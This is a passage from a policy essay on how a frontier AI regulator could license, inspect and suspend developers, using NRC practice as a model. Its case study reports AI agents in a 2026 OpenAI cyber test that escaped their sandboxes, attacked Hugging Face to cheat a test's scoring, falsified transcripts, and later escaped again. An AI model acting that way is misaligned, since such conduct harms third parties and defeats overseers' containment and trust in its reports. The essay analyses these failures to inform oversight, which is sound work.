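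A frontier AI regulator would not need many inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at most nuclear plants, and even three at each of ten AI developers would total only 30. But they would need expensive support. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in one investigation, for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, writes that the government lacks machine learning experts and that speed may be the most important thing an AI regulator needs.

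No regulator can act as fast as AI agents. When one of its most severe alerts fires, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could make a similar rule a condition of the license. The developer would have to pause the activity without waiting for an order, and the regulator would decide when it could resume.

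Hearings have to be quick too. The DEA took five years to reach a final decision on Morris & Dickson, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in that time. A developer under suspension could lose its lead over competitors in weeks, so it needs a chance to contest the order within days. For example, the law could make an interim order lapse after 30 days unless the agency has held a hearing.

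Keeping service running during a suspension may be easier for AI than for electricity, because a developer whose newest model is suspended can often move customers back to the previous one. That doesn't help if the fault lies in the company rather than the model. Customers would then have to move to a competitor, which may not have enough computing power to serve them all. A regulator could require developers to tell it in advance which hospitals, utilities and government agencies depend on them.

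### What a suspension could stop

"Suspension" could mean stopping anything from a single experiment to a whole company.

| What stops | When it would fit | Who loses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The model behaves dangerously in training | The developer, which loses time | It can move its chips to another run |
| Internal use of a model | Agents misbehave inside the company | The developer's own researchers | Inspectors need internal logs |
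| Tool access, such as the internet or running code | The model is safe to talk to but not to act alone | Users of AI agents | Developers have to build the controls in advance |
| New releases | The developer cannot show that it tests properly | The developer and customers waiting for the model | Models already in use stay as they are |
| All service | The developer cannot control its models or defies a narrower order | Every customer | Sudden harm to people who depend on the service |

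The cost of a suspension to the developer varies widely. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Stopping it wastes $7.2 million a day if the chips sit idle, but very little if the developer can use them for something else. Stopping all service would cost a company with $65 billion in annual revenue about $178 million a day. A narrow suspension can therefore remove the danger but does little to punish the developer. To make it a deterrent, the regulator could add a fine or delay the developer's next release.

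Developers would have to separate these activities before a regulator could suspend them one at a time. If the same agents write a company's code, run its experiments and answer its customers, it is hard to check whether the company has obeyed an order to stop one use. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a modern AI system combines several models with other software, so an order against a single model may not address the source of the danger.

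### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights, and Smith notes that anyone can then download or modify the model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing permission for the release has little effect. When a company recalls a medicine, pharmacies send back their stock, and whatever is left eventually expires. Copies of weights do not expire, and the people who have them may be in any country. A regulator could order the developer and the websites hosting the weights to take them down, which would slow new downloads, and it could fine the developer or refuse its next release. But it could not stop people who already had copies from using them.

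A published model is hard to retrieve, so a regulator that wants to control open models has to act before publication. It need not ban them, since open weights let outside researchers study a model and small firms adapt it. If a new open model is no more capable than those already available, publishing it adds little danger and approval should be quick. Security is also a natural license condition, because a stolen model is as hard to retrieve as a published one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved copies of the model responsible into restricted storage, which was useful only because nobody else had copies.

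### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent tries to exploit a particular flaw in a program. Some tasks may have had no solution; according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

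Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that OpenAI provided for installing software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents reached the internet through the same server and found leaked login credentials. About 700 agents then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

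METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to bypass. Some agents declined to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to run the case under rules like the NRC's.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What NRC-style rules could have required |
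|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | A report to the agency |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | A stop until somebody explained the alert |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline | An inspection before any restart |
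| July 7 | Cyber tests resumed | The agency's consent |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | A report to the same agency |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | An immediately effective order |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | The same step, five days earlier |

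### Who would report

Reactor operators must phone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of less serious events. If a similar rule had covered unauthorized internet access by AI agents, a regulator would have received a report more than six weeks before the attack. The people responsible for OpenAI's response in July did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. If OpenAI had been required to report the board to a regulator, its own staff would probably have found it harder to overlook.

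Hugging Face would have reported as well. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two firms connected their investigations three days later, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. An agency with both reports might have made the connection sooner.

It is less certain that an agency would have acted on the May report, since it might have received dozens of similar ones from several companies and treated this one as minor. The July 5 report would have been much harder to dismiss, because agents in a hacking test had taken control of a server that was supposed to help contain them. The strongest argument for a regulator in this case is the restart two days later, which OpenAI approved on its own.

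The later investigation also depended on OpenAI's permission. METR praises OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI limited the period under study to June 26 to July 13, could redact anything that was not already public and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. An NRC inspector would start with these excluded subjects, because they show who knew what in May and whether the repairs will work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, and narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

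### How serious it was

The NRC's four considerations point in different directions.

- Actual harm was moderate. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but the agents got into another company's systems.
- Potential harm was greater. By July 19 other agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- Oversight suffered. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.
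- Willfulness is open to dispute. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, but staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue.

By the NRC's examples for reactors, the case falls between Level I and Level II. The sandbox failed when OpenAI needed it. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Level II seems fair for the harm done, and Level I seems fair if the agency gives more weight to the harm that could have followed. A new agency would have no earlier cases to guide it, so it should publish examples before it rates any violations.

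The willfulness finding matters more than the level. Willfulness concerns what people knew, so it would not be established by the fact that one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Careless disregard would be a plausible finding if the staff who let the run continue on June 27 understood that the agents were getting past their restrictions. If the staff saw only odd network traffic, letting the run continue would be an ordinary mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which fits either account.

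### What the agency would order

On July 20 an agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop every test of that kind, shut down the model family involved, preserve the logs and weights, and warn anyone whose accounts the agents had used. OpenAI did most of this without an order. It began disabling ExploitGym that day, reported that all work with the model family had stopped by July 23, and found another copy still running on July 29. An order would have saved a few days at most, and would mainly have given the agency control over the restart.

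A regulator would have had little reason to suspend ChatGPT. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Inspectors would want to repeat the company's own measurement, but if it is roughly right, suspending ChatGPT would hurt customers without removing the danger.

A second incident would justify a broader suspension. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The flaw was different, but OpenAI had the same duty to contain the model, and the NRC would look back two years for earlier violations. An agency could reasonably have stopped all training in which OpenAI's most capable models had access to tools. Revocation would make sense only if the company hid incidents, defied an order or kept failing after promising repairs.

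The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written in response to the Hugging Face attack, might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. The bill's penalties, however, are large enough to matter. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, about 11 percent of daily revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year.

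### Whether to refer it

Under the NRC's agreement with the Justice Department, the likelihood of national news coverage is enough reason to alert prosecutors early. A referral for the break-in itself would be harder to justify, because US hacking law generally requires that a person meant to get in without permission. Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime.

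The better criminal case would be for lying to a regulator. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, California alleges in a civil lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Even if true, this might not be illegal, because a company may have no duty to publish every incident. If the law required companies to report every incident to a regulator, omitting one would be a violation, and lying about one could be a crime.

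For now, officials have to use general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate controls and violated the state's unfair competition law (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A separate suit, which OpenAI calls meritless, seeks a court order (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A judge could impose conditions much like a regulator's, but would have to rely on the two sides' experts to decide what those conditions should be.

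### Pauses that companies choose

OpenAI imposed something like a suspension on itself twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. On September 20, after the second escape, it stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown ways to reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before training resumed on October 1.

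This was serious work, and 11 days may have been enough. But OpenAI chose the scope of the pause, wrote and graded the test, and decided when to restart. It announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after the event. Just before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had published vulnerabilities from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

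A regulator might have ordered a pause of the same length, but it would have listed the conditions for restarting at the start, sent its own staff to test the repairs and published its reasons. Other developers could then have fixed the same flaws, and the public would have known that the models were running again.

Lawmakers could require official approval before a restart, as at Davis-Besse. The requirement should depend on the incident, so that a company cannot avoid it by continuing to run. If developers needed approval to end every pause, they would hesitate to pause.

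Anthropic also stopped some work in August, including outside cyber tests of its models and its riskier training environments. But in February it had weakened a more general promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic reasonably argued that a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one. A company's promise is still a poor substitute for a license condition because the company can rewrite it at will, as Anthropic did, while a reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to change its license. A regulator's order could also bind competitors, which would address much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone.

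### License the model or the company

Anderljung and colleagues consider two ways to enforce safety standards. A supervisory authority could identify and punish violations, or the government could license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. They think licensing may be needed because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and models can spread quickly and are hard to control once released. Smith proposes a separate license for each stage. Microsoft might need one for its data center, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

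In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI proposed a stricter licensing plan, which would require a national regulator's license for large training runs and ban AI systems that can break out of their environments. A ban is clearer than a duty to be careful, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether it can escape. Testing can itself be dangerous, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A workable ban would need an exception for tests in approved facilities.

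Some proposals in Washington now amount to licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which AI companies would need a charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, which would give prosecutors a clear case against anyone who knowingly lied. Giving Congress this decision is the plan's weakest feature, because a vote on one company would depend at least as much on its political allies as on its safety record.

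A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal AI department. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorization to develop advanced models and could lose it for violations. The department could also disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or order changes to it, both useful steps short of revocation. People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Because recklessness is easier to prove than intent, the bill could reach managers who ignore warnings. However, the threat of prison might also discourage engineers from reporting their own mistakes.

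Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers, not particular models. Most proposals identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. That measure is getting worse, because a model can also improve by using more computing on each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 California bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their approach is compatible with licensing.

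The Hugging Face attack supports licensing companies rather than model releases. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a release license would not have covered it, and the failures were in the company's sandboxes, monitoring and communication between teams. However, a licensing requirement triggered by spending could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and a single license for a whole company is awkward to suspend in part. A power to add individual companies would reduce the first problem, and combining the company license with separate permissions for risky activities would avoid the second.

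Ball also proposed in 2025 that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Losing a certificate would work a little like losing a license, and private certifiers could hire experts and revise standards faster than an agency can. But developers would choose their certifiers, which would tempt certifiers to be lenient. Losing a certificate would also do little in a case like Hugging Face, where the company's own agents caused the damage and no customer was involved.

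### Capture, delay and vague standards

Critics of licensing worry that a few powerful companies would end up controlling the regulator. This is a real danger because the agency would deal with the same handful of firms every month and hire from the same small group of experts. Complicated licensing rules could also protect those companies from new competitors, as Smith warns.

Capture can also happen without a regulator. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on invitations. Giving groups like METR the same right, which is close to the tripartism Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, would also let outsiders notice if the regulator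 became too friendly with the companies.

Delay is a stronger objection. If a useful model waits six months for approval, people lose six months of its benefits, and officials get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. A deadline would help, such as letting a developer release a model after 30 days unless the agency had objected in writing. The agency would then sometimes let a dangerous model through because its staff ran out of time, so it should be able to extend the deadline once for the most capable models and for any whose weights the developer plans to publish.

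Vague standards may be the hardest problem. If a license required only that a model be "safe", an official could reject almost any application, and a court might refuse to enforce the rule. Smith concedes that the science of testing AI is at an early stage. A regulator should therefore begin with duties that do not depend on predicting what a model will do. It can require developers to run monitors during every test that uses reduced safeguards, name a person who can stop any run, report escapes within a day and keep complete logs. OpenAI adopted several rules of this kind after the attack, and the first two would probably have prevented or shortened it.

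Enforced self-regulation, as in American coal mines, could add more duties, as long as the regulator really examined each developer's safety plan before approving it. The regulator could also compare plans from different developers and turn the best practices into general rules once it had evidence that they worked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A frontier AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies than the NRC oversees reactors. Every serious sanction would fall on one of the largest companies in the country. The agency would also have few cases to show whether its methods worked, and no practical way to test them by treating some companies differently from others.

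AI changes much faster than reactors do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched o1 in coding and mathematics within months. License conditions written for one generation of models might be irrelevant to the next. Conditions on how a company behaves, such as who can stop a training run, should last longer than conditions on a model's size or abilities. The regulator would still need authority to change its rules quickly, though that would give companies less certainty.

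Regulators also have no established test for whether an AI system is safe to restart, whereas inspectors can measure a reactor lid against a known standard. In OpenAI's September test, agents tried to escape and found new flaws, which the company then fixed. That is good evidence that those routes are closed, but weaker evidence about routes nobody found. A regulator could restore permission in stages, starting with low-risk work under close monitoring. AI is easier to handle in one respect, because a model that nobody is running does nothing, while a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

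National security makes it harder to keep the regulator independent. The armed forces and intelligence agencies may come to depend on models that the regulator wants to suspend. Officials could block a justified suspension, or demand an unjustified one because they dislike a company. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that the second danger is real. Letting an independent commission decide, and requiring it to publish its reasons, would limit both dangers, although some evidence would have to stay secret. An exemption for military use should be narrow and signed by a senior official, so that one contract doesn't protect the company's entire business.

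Foreign developers are probably the best reason for caution. A US regulator can stop companies from selling unlicensed AI services in the United States, much as the FDA can block imports from foreign factories, but it cannot stop a laboratory abroad from training a model or Americans from downloading one that a foreign company has published. If American companies had to stop for long periods while foreign competitors did not, the most capable models might come from developers that no US agency can inspect.

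This objection grows stronger the longer a suspension lasts. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September, and a regulator with enough staff might need only somewhat longer to verify the same repairs. A delay of a few weeks is acceptable after a serious failure, especially if the alternative is a company running agents it cannot contain. An open-ended halt to all advanced development would be much harder to justify without an agreement among the main countries. This is also a reason to build the middle rungs first, since inspections, reports and proportionate fines delay American companies very little.
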